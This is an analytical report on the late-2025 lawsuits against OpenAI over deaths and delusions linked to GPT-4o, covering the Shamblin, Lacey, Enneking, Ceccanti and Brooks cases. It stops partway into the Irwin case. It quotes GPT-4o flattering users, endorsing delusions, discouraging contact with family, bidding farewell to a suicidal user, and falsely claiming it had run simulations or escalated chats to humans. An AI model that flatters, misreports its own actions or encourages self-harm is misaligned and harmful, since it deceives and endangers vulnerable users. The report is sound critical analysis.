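# The late-2025 lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and delusions linked to GPT-4o

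## GPT-4o and the claim that it was rushed and built to flatter

Between 6 November and 29 December 2025, users, bereaved relatives and estates filed nine lawsuits in California against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The conversations at issue ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The plaintiffs blame the product's design for suicides, a killing and episodes of delusion. The first plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI launched the model before testing it properly.

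The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven of the suits on a single day, and Tech Justice Law Project (2025) summarizes them. The December suits concern one household in Greenwich, Connecticut, where Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's heirs also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner (Fortune, 2025), in a suit that First County Bank brought as her executor, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The law firm Hagens Berman (2026) announced a separate suit by Soelberg's estate.

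| Person | Age | Home | Harm alleged | Court | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Death by suicide | Superior Court, Los Angeles | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | Death by suicide | Superior Court, San Francisco | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | Death by suicide | Superior Court, San Francisco | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Death by suicide | Superior Court, Los Angeles | 6 Nov 2025 |
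| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Delusions | Superior Court, San Francisco | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Delusions | Superior Court, Los Angeles | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Delusions | Superior Court, Los Angeles | 6 Nov 2025 |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | Connecticut | Killed by her son | Superior Court, San Francisco | 11 Dec 2025 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | Connecticut | Killed his mother, then himself | US District Court, Northern District of California | 29 Dec 2025 |

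A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit and sets out the plaintiff's still unproven allegations. In a wrongful death claim, relatives sue for their own loss when someone's death is another party's legal fault. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff seeks to hold a maker responsible for injuries from a defective product, including one sold without a needed warning.

The seven November plaintiffs all allege that in spring 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present a new version of its Gemini model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. They say this left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. By their account, leading safety researchers then resigned, and OpenAI did not use tools it had that could have detected and interrupted dangerous chats.

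Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks gives a detailed version of the allegation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin makes the same charge of a decision to "curtail safety testing and rush ChatGPT onto the market", and Ortutay's *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025) quotes it from the Lacey suit. Lawyers were still making the allegation in June 2026, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

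### What the evidence from 2024 supports

The lawyers rely largely on press reports and public statements for their account of events inside OpenAI. We can check that account against two investigations from 2024: a July article in the Washington Post, which the Sun Journal reprinted, and *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model...* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), which Fortune published in October. Both rely mainly on anonymous sources.

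The reporting supports the plaintiffs' claim about the race with Google. People familiar with the launch told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference the next day. OpenAI denied this and said its release dates depended only on its own safety and readiness processes. Neither article mentions an earlier plan to launch later in the year.

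Press reports also support the lawsuits' claim that testing was compressed into a single week. According to the Washington Post, this happened despite complaints from employees. A source told Kahn and colleagues that testing took nine days, with people working more than 20 hours a day. Neither article gives the length of the original plan, so they don't support the lawsuits' claim that it was "months". Testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, the company's published safety report on the model, describes more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) working from early March to late June 2024. This supports OpenAI on the amount of testing but counts slightly against it on the timing, since the work continued for about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI held back some multimedia features for further safety work, which may account for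 part of the overlap.

The lawyers also allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. But a source in the Fortune article said that safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who answered that the timing could not change. The same article reports that Altman forced an early release of a later model, o1, over staff objections. Murati may still have been acting on an order from Altman, but the Brooks complaint cites no source for such an order.

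A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, did use the word "squeezed" in an interview with the Washington Post, and added that this was "just not the best way to do it". In the same interview he said the week was enough to complete the tests. He described weeks of rehearsals and a fallback plan, agreed with company leaders in April, to launch an older model that the team had already tested if anything alarming turned up. The lawyers leave this out. They report that employees were "dismayed" at the treatment of the testing protocol, but omit the newspaper's remark that those employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The article does include the most damaging line, that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and attributes it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

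A larger difficulty for the plaintiffs is that the hurried tests were meant to assess catastrophic risks. They were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Another month of testing would have taught OpenAI more about bioweapons and hacking, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it would have shown how GPT-4o talks to an isolated person over several weeks.

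The category closest to the plaintiffs' claims is persuasion, a model's power to change people's views. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" persuasion rating, not the "medium" it had received. Under its own rules, OpenAI could not release a model rated high. The company attributed the later result to a flaw in the test method. A model that can talk people into a conspiracy theory at least resembles the one the plaintiffs describe, and this episode bears more directly on their injuries than anything else reported about the launch.

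The Brooks lawyers have a better argument about testing, which would apply even if OpenAI had not rushed GPT-4o. They infer from the report OpenAI published with its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for harmful content with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions in those tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI used conversations of several turns. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission of 26 August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" over long exchanges. If the inference holds, OpenAI tested GPT-4o under conditions quite unlike those in which the plaintiffs came to harm.

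The resignations give the plaintiffs partial support. The lawyers' press release says that top safety researchers "resigned in protest". Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, left within days of the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". But he was protesting the company's general direction and its rationing of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, whose departure became public the day after the launch, had been absent from the company since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. William Saunders, whom the lawyers quote on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out.

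Tech Justice Law Project stated in its press release that OpenAI "chose not to activate" the idle tools. In the Brooks complaint, the same lawyers are less definite, pleading that either the safeguards failed or OpenAI chose not to deploy them for conversations that reinforce delusions. They note that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text. Adam Raine's parents had made the same comparison when they sued in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

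They also cite an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who ran OpenAI's classifiers (programs that label text) on one of Brooks's conversations. The classifiers flagged 83 percent of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for over-validation, 86 percent for unwavering agreement and 91 percent for affirming the user's uniqueness. The rates varied between conversations.

Adler's figures are good evidence that OpenAI had the means to spot the pattern. They don't show whether anyone had connected those classifiers to ChatGPT, let alone turned them off. The copyright comparison is weaker, because refusing to provide a song lyric requires checking only one request, while a delusion can build over hundreds of messages that each seem harmless. OpenAI's concession that safeguards degrade over a long conversation also suggests that at least some of them were running.

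### How training on approval can produce flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and praise users instead of telling them what is accurate or good for them. It can arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the relevant part of the company's training. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

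An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user submits a poor business plan, and answers are scored only on accuracy and approval. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy gets 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.78 to 0.50. If approval gets 60 percent instead, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.54. Repeated over a great many prompts, that small preference makes the model flattering in general.

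People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' choices. They also said OpenAI staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI's published rules count against the claim that GPT-4o was built to flatter. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic", as Adler told Fortune (2025). Adler was criticizing the company for training and releasing a model whose goals plainly differed from the ones it wanted. On this evidence, OpenAI rewarded approval, benefited from the result and failed to enforce its own rule. Brooks's lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI specifically intended its features to deepen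 dependency and prolong sessions, but they argue this mainly from the replies Brooks received. Internal documents on what OpenAI measured and rewarded would be better evidence of its intent than any transcript.

Persistent memory is one of two other features said to make flattery more potent. It carries details from earlier chats into new ones, so ChatGPT can endorse a belief on Monday and treat it as established background on Thursday. The Brooks lawyers allege that OpenAI introduced memory through GPT-4o and turned it on by default. The dates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) do not fit the first claim. OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024, three months before it released GPT-4o, and extended it to free and paying users that September.

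The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past conversations rather than only on saved facts. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, wrote that this made "a huge difference to the way ChatGPT works". OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Users can switch the feature off.

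ChatGPT also has a human-like manner. It writes "I understand" and "I'm here for you", ends answers with a follow-up question and is available at any hour. The plaintiffs argue that this leads people to treat the program as a confidant, whose praise carries more weight than a tool's. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who sits on a well-being council that OpenAI set up, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o's sycophancy "kept a lot of people glued to it". Other users value the same quality, and one man in the article credits the model with talking him out of suicide.

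### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users so heavily that people posted its answers as jokes. OpenAI said the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

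OpenAI's explanation matches the mechanism above. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

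The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect if it flattered them. OpenAI acknowledged that none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful output, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these reports against the favourable results, released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

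Another admission may matter more in court, because failure-to-warn claims depend on what a maker knew or should have known. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year before, and that this "wasn't a primary focus". It also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

### An early launch or later changes?

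The dates given by the plaintiffs' own lawyers are a problem for the rushed-launch theory. In their petition to have one judge handle the California cases together, which the court granted in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they wrote that all eight cases then at issue (the seven November suits and Raine) involved "deaths and harms that arose in or after April 2025". By that April, GPT-4o had been in public use for almost eleven months, and OpenAI counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over roughly that period.

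The Brooks complaint shows the difficulty more clearly. Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 and found it helpful. "Then and without warning, the product changed", his lawyers write, and they link his delusions in May 2025 to the memory upgrade and sycophancy problems of April 2025. A hurried test in May 2024 could hardly have caught a memory feature that did not yet exist or a reward signal that OpenAI had not yet added.

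The withdrawn update cannot be the whole explanation either. It was live for about four days, and Brooks's conversations took place after OpenAI had removed it. The memory change is a more plausible explanation in his case, because it reached paying users first and Brooks subscribed in May, soon after he began discussing his mathematical ideas. According to the Wall Street Journal, the version OpenAI restored was the March 2025 model, which "remained sycophantic". Some of the sycophancy therefore predates the April update, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far back it goes.

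The plaintiffs could reply that ChatGPT's audience was growing fast, from about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 to 700 million by August, so serious cases would have become more numerous even if the model had stayed the same. Lawyers also selected the eight cases, which are therefore not a representative sample of when harm began. At least one complaint does tie the damage to the model itself. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' note *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the Shamblin family dates the damage from ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o. The plaintiffs could also argue that the launch was an early sign of a habit, since OpenAI again went ahead in April 2025 while some of its own testers had doubts.

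Even so, later changes to GPT-4o fit the dates better than its launch does. This need not weaken the suits. The claim that OpenAI altered GPT-4o in early 2025 without testing for sycophancy rests on the company's signed account of its own mistake. The claim about May 2024 rests on anonymous sources, who described tests for a different kind of danger. The rushed launch is a more vivid story about motive, which may be why the lawyers lead with it.

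### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. In a public question session that October, Altman called it "a model that some users really love" and one "that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. Outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The company gave commercial reasons, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help its admirers had asked for. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1 percent could still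 be hundreds of thousands of people.

The announcement did not mention the lawsuits or any danger to users. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had given a further reason in internal meetings: the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

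## The four suicide cases: Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti

Four of the seven November suits concern people who died by suicide between June and August 2025. Zane Shamblin's parents attached the log of his last conversation to their complaint, and CNN's reporters have read it. But for his earlier chats, and for the other three people, outsiders have mostly extracts and summaries that relatives and lawyers chose to release.

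### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin was studying computer science at Texas A&M University when he began using ChatGPT for coursework in October 2023. The next month he asked how it was going, and it answered that it was "just a computer program" without feelings. In January 2024 he confided that he overthought things and kept putting off finding a therapist. ChatGPT praised his father for supporting the idea and encouraged Shamblin to go. The complaint, filed by Tech Justice Law Project and two other firms, cites this exchange to support its argument that the product was safe at first and that OpenAI then changed it.

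By late 2024 ChatGPT was writing to Shamblin in slang, like a friend, and he had nicknamed it "byte". He was also becoming anxious and depressed, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants that December. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report in CNN's *You're not rushing. You're just ready* that his parents had noticed a change by Thanksgiving, when he came home overweight and withdrawn.

His lawyers blame ChatGPT for the decline. But his depression and ChatGPT's new manner appeared at about the same time, and a depressed person may turn to a chatbot because he is already withdrawing from people. In August 2023, two months before his first chat, he also told his parents that he had considered suicide in high school.

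Shamblin finished a master's degree in May 2025. He told his family he was applying for jobs, but admitted in his suicide note that he had never applied for one. On 31 May he started a conversation with ChatGPT that continued until 4 July. Two days in, he wrote that he had thought every day for about two months about a "way out". They talked for almost four more hours, and ChatGPT twice mentioned 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It also told him that it noticed him and wasn't going anywhere.

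Shamblin stopped answering his parents' calls on 4 June. When he felt guilty five days later about ignoring his mother's birthday, ChatGPT told him "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'". On 17 June police broke down his door after his parents asked for a welfare check. He phoned them while the officers were there, and that was the last time they heard his voice. ChatGPT described the check as "violating" and, four days later, praised him for not answering a call from his father.

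The lawyers slightly overstate their case when they write that nothing in Shamblin's chats had suggested a problem with his parents. He had told ChatGPT that a call from his mother made him panic and wonder what he had done wrong. ChatGPT's reply introduced a grievance, describing a history of "judgment" and "eggshells" that he had not mentioned in this extract.

Other extracts are less one-sided. On 4 July, three weeks before his death, ChatGPT offered to help Shamblin write a short message letting his family know he was still alive. Around the same time, it said it was "letting a human take over from here". When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, it said it could not, and explained that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy.

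### Shamblin's last conversation

Shamblin opened his last chat at 11:36 p.m. on 24 July, while drinking alone in his parked car. Within four minutes he hinted that he meant to die, and ChatGPT offered to keep him company. At 11:48 he wrote that he knew people were rooting for him and that an aunt had driven to his apartment to check on him. ChatGPT called her visit a sign of love but did not suggest that he ring her.

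Just after midnight he said he had written pages of goodbye notes, and ChatGPT complimented the writing. At 12:11 it told him "i'm not gonna try to drag you back into the light". By 12:30 he had told it that he intended to kill himself, had written a note and had access to the means. Crisis workers treat that combination as an emergency.

For the next few hours he counted down his remaining drinks while ChatGPT asked him questions about his life, some arranged as squares on a bingo card. Kuznia and colleagues found that it occasionally suggested he could change his mind, and once promised that he would not be weak for staying. The lawyers leave that promise out of their narrative but include an exchange from around 2 a.m., when he asked why he was stalling and ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't. They argue that he was still undecided, and his question is good evidence for this.

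At 3:14 he recalled a night in high school when his cat had kept him from suicide. Two minutes later, ChatGPT told him that the cat would be waiting for him. A counsellor would probably have asked what could keep him alive now. When he mentioned at 3:52 that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, ChatGPT replied that this "ain't failure. it's just timing".

ChatGPT answered Shamblin's goodbyes at 3:54 and 3:59 with farewells. Its safety message first appeared at 4:08, about four and a half hours into the conversation. Within two minutes he sent five versions of the same goodbye, and each time ChatGPT replied that a human would take over. Only one of the five replies included the 988 number. When he sent another version at 4:11, ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell. He died shortly afterwards.

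The family's lawyers call the 4:11 message a final plea. OpenAI could argue that he was rewording his text until the safety message went away. There is some reason to doubt this, because the log shows that he had been resending messages with small changes all night, including when no safety message had appeared. The 4:11 version was also almost identical to the one he had sent at 3:59, before the first safety message. Whether the safeguard triggered seems to have depended more on details of the latest message than on the intent he had stated over the previous hours.

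Two other details in the log help OpenAI. Shamblin knew he was talking to software, and at 12:32 he thanked ChatGPT for its words "even if they're optimized for the best generated answer". He also wrote that he had spent the past month dealing with AI more than with people, from 11 in the morning until 3 at night, but he attributed those hours to a different chat site, where he wrote role-play stories. The lawyers quote his statement about the hours as evidence of his dependence on "an AI product", but some of the isolation that the family blames on ChatGPT may involve another company's service.

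The complaint also shows signs of hurried drafting. In Tech Justice Law's public summary of the case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave Zane Shamblin "detailed instructions". They repeat this in the complaint's legal claims, but their narrative describes encouragement and quotes no instructions. They also refer to "vulnerable minor users like Zane", who was 23. They may have carried these passages over from a case about a teenager.

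Shamblin's parents want a court to make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm, refuse requests for such information without exception and alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They also ask for warnings about dependency and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

An alert to his parents might have made the greatest difference that night. In June they had been able to see his phone's location. If he was still sharing it, an alert at 12:30 a.m. would have left them more than three hours to send help. The effect of ending the conversation is harder to judge, since it would have stopped the encouragement but also left him alone with his plan.

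### Amaurie Lacey

Amaurie Lacey was 17 when he died on 2 June 2025. His father, Cedric, is suing. In Tech Justice Law's case summary, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew Lacey into an intense relationship and that he gave up other activities and friendships. After some weeks, they say, it gave him explicit instructions for suicide, which he followed. The summary does not cover how he began using ChatGPT, when he first disclosed suicidal thoughts or whether the program ever directed him to a crisis line.

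The main allegation in the Lacey case concerns dangerous information, whereas the Shamblin log is mostly about encouragement. The allegation conflicts with GPT-4o's perfect score on OpenAI's single-prompt tests for refusing self-harm instructions, but there are at least two ways to reconcile them. Weeks of conversation may have weakened the model's refusals, which OpenAI has admitted can happen. Or Lacey may have phrased his questions so that they looked harmless.

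OpenAI would prefer the second explanation, because it could then argue that he had got round a working safeguard. But the lawyers allege in the Shamblin complaint that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users what they meant. If so, OpenAI could have foreseen that a distressed teenager might get round the safeguard with a harmless-looking question. The full log should show what he asked and what information ChatGPT already had about him.

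Because Lacey was a minor, OpenAI could have warned his parents as well as him. In the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers accuse the company of failing to tell "parents of minors" about known hazards. Cedric Lacey could have taken away his son's phone or insisted on reading the chats, whereas Shamblin's parents had no such authority over an adult son living in another state.

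The lawyers' argument about vulnerability also fits a 17-year-old better than it fits Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate. They contend, in his case too, that young people's brains leave them craving connection while they struggle to control impulses.

Lacey's age also raises the question of whether OpenAI knew he was a minor. The Shamblin lawyers say that, as of October 2025, the sign-up page asked new users for a birthdate. If Lacey had given his true age, OpenAI could have applied stricter rules to his account. Kuznia and colleagues report that the company added parental controls in the autumn of 2025, months after his death. American law generally lets minors cancel contracts, which could make it harder for OpenAI to rely on its terms of use.

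These facts make the father's demand for protection more modest than the Shamblins', because society already accepts many limits on what companies may offer to children. They don't establish that ChatGPT caused his son's death. The father's lawyers say OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o properly before release instead of learning from its effects on the public.

### Joshua Enneking

Joshua Enneking, from Florida, died in August 2025. The lawyers' petition gives his age as both 32 and 26, and other accounts agree on 26. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the lawyers allege that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length over several months, and that it affirmed his feeling that death was the only way out and gave him detailed information about lethal means. They do not describe how he started using ChatGPT or say whether it offered a crisis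 line. Their wording implies that he already felt this way, so OpenAI will probably ask when the feeling began.

The most distinctive allegation concerns alerts to the authorities. According to Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*, published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, Enneking asked ChatGPT what kinds of messages would lead to a "human review". It replied that it would alert the authorities if a user described "imminent plans" with specifics. On the day of his death, he gave it those specifics for hours, reporting each step as he completed it, but nobody came.

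Enneking's mother, Karen, and her lawyers say that he was asking for rescue, and the published facts make this the more convincing reading. Someone trying to avoid detection might ask the same question, but would be unlikely to send exactly the details that he believed would bring the police. A complete log could change how the case looks if, for example, it showed that ChatGPT later corrected its answer or urged him to call someone himself.

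The Shamblin log supports the allegation, because ChatGPT also promised human help there that did not arrive. Language models can produce plausible but false text about their own workings, just as they can about anything else. This kind of error is especially dangerous because a person who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. The family argues that OpenAI should have had people ready to step in, and that ChatGPT should never have described a system that did not exist. Florida's attorney general has named Enneking as one reason for the state's own suit against OpenAI.

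### Joe Ceccanti

Joe Ceccanti, 48, differs from the other three because his family describes him as having lost touch with reality rather than having spent months discussing suicide. He hoped to use ChatGPT to create sustainable housing (Bansal, 2026, *Her husband wanted to use ChatGPT to create sustainable housing*, the Guardian). His widow, Kate Fox, is suing. In *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* (Tech Justice Law), her lawyers write that he was an early user who had no trouble with the program until GPT-4o arrived, and that he then became delusional.

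Fox told the Guardian that Ceccanti had no history of depression and was not suicidal. By her count, his conversations with ChatGPT ran to 55,000 pages. He eventually unplugged his computer and quit ChatGPT. On the third day after quitting, his family found him enraged and acting strangely, apparently unaware that anything was wrong with him. He moved to a friend's home in Portland and later started using ChatGPT again, then stopped a second time after about a month.

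He died on 7 August, a few days after stopping. Shortly before his death, he behaved erratically in a stranger's yard and spent time in a crisis centre. Witnesses told Fox that in his last moments he smiled and shouted "I'm great!" to workers who asked if he was all right.

Delusion could lead to death here without triggering safeguards that detect suicidal language, because a person who feels wonderful, or believes that ordinary dangers do not apply to him, may never write that he wants to die. In the Shamblin complaint, the same lawyers argue that ChatGPT should also have refused to go along with delusions. For Ceccanti, that would have meant acting months earlier, while he was still discussing his projects.

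The timing is a difficulty for Fox because both crises she describes came after Ceccanti had stopped using ChatGPT, so there was no final conversation in which it could have encouraged him. Her lawyers could argue that quitting abruptly set off the crises, or that the delusions continued on their own once established. OpenAI could answer that he had developed a psychotic illness that would have appeared anyway, and that his obsessive use was a symptom of it. His medical records and the content of those 55,000 pages would help decide between these accounts, particularly if they show when the first strange beliefs appeared and whether he or ChatGPT introduced them.

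In their petition, the lawyers attribute all four deaths to the same sequence of "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". Delusional disorder describes Ceccanti well but Shamblin poorly, because Shamblin, though despairing on his last night, understood that he was talking to an AI.

### Which safeguards failed?

| Person | Safeguard that allegedly failed | Facts that may help OpenAI | Public evidence |
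|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Recognizing a crisis in a long chat; bringing in a human being | Suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT; crisis line given in June and on the last night; long hours on another chat site | Log of the last night; extracts from earlier months |
| Lacey | Refusing dangerous instructions; protecting a minor | None yet public | Lawyers' summary |
| Enneking | Refusing dangerous information; alerting someone to an imminent plan | He may have been suicidal before ChatGPT affirmed the feeling | Lawyers' summary; brief quotations in the press |
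| Ceccanti | Noticing and interrupting a delusion | He had stopped using ChatGPT days before he died | Lawyers' summary; his wife's account to the press |

The lawyers say that changes in OpenAI's rules kept ChatGPT talking to suicidal users when it should have stopped. From 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to give suicidal users "a space" to feel heard. In February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from the list of forbidden content to a section that called for extra care.

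However, Kuznia and colleagues note that the new rules told ChatGPT not just to listen but also to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources where applicable. In Shamblin's last conversation, ChatGPT gave no crisis line for four and a half hours. His log is stronger evidence that GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules than that the rules were at fault. The family can use that finding too, because a company with sensible rules still has to check that its product follows them.

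Four deaths alone cannot show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. The lawyers cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. Each family therefore needs evidence about its own relative, and so far only the Shamblins have published a full conversation.

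The same figure makes the Shamblins' proposed alerts difficult to design. A system that contacted a relative after every worrying remark would raise many false alarms, and some people would stop confiding in ChatGPT or anyone else. A higher threshold would avoid much of this, and Shamblin would still have passed it hours before he died, as would Enneking, by his family's account. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, widened access to crisis lines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. None of these measures would have alerted an adult user's family.

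## The delusion cases and the killing of Suzanne Adams

Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden survived, so they can testify about what they believed and when. Brooks also let an outside researcher read his whole transcript, which makes his case the easiest of the three to follow step by step.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks founded a recruiting business in Ontario and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it did so correctly. When he said that current mathematics seemed like a "2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. Over the following days he developed a theory that numbers are not fixed but emerge over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics".

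Praise alone might have done little damage, but ChatGPT also supplied false evidence. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project write that when he asked for proof, it said it had run successful simulations. It then told him the theory could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. At 2:56 a.m. on 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT answered that he had already "cracked 1024-bit keys" and that his code would work outside the chat, claims that he, as a recruiter, could not easily check.

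Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by the lawyers' count. An honest answer to any of those questions might have ended the episode. When he said on 19 May that his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT assured him that he was neither manic nor delusional, and cited his requests for peer review and verification as part of the evidence.

ChatGPT helped him write emails to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies. It also advised him to call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. When nobody replied to the emails, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The lawyers say he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, and forgot to eat.

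Brooks came out of his delusion by describing his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. His lawyers can argue that a competitor's product behaved more safely. But Gemini was responding to a summary with no earlier chats with Brooks to draw on, while ChatGPT was responding after a long history with him. GPT-4o might have given the same answer as Gemini in a new chat with memory switched off. That would still help Brooks's case, because it would suggest that memory and conversation length caused the danger.

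ChatGPT then wrote to Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", although OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger such a review from a chat. The Shamblin log contains the same false promise of human attention. Brooks also emailed OpenAI and, after several automated replies, a support agent wrote that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". That statement is useful to his lawyers, though a support agent is a poor witness to how OpenAI designed GPT-4o.

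He claims damage to his career, finances, reputation and relationships. The harm to his reputation should be the easiest to document, because he sent his warnings to strangers under his own name.

### Steven Adler's analysis of the transcript

*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that Adler contacted Brooks and obtained the full three-week transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Fortune (2025) reports that he studied all of it. The classifier figures in the lawsuit come from a much smaller sample, a single conversation called "Chronoarithmic Time Travel" with just over 200 messages from ChatGPT.

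OpenAI's classifiers flagged 82 percent of those messages for constant positivity, and even more for over-validation, unwavering agreement and affirming that Brooks was unique. They flagged all but about 30 of the messages for unwavering agreement. In one message, ChatGPT praised Brooks's instinct as he considered pressing the National Security Agency harder.

The four measures are less independent than they look, since one gushing message can set off all four classifiers. The lawyers also give no comparable rates for ordinary conversations. ChatGPT may be constantly positive about recipes too, in which case a high score on that measure would be weak evidence of delusion. The figures for uniqueness and agreement are more useful, because they describe what ChatGPT was endorsing when Brooks needed someone to disagree with him. His 50 questions and the emails he sent are better evidence of how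 the messages affected his mind, which none of the measures can show.

### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, a cybersecurity worker on the autism spectrum, had paid for ChatGPT since March 2024 and used it mainly for work, even after a painful breakup that December. In April 2025 he began discussing physics with it, and by 18 May he had told his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, that he had found a way to travel faster than light, which he called the "ChronoDrive".

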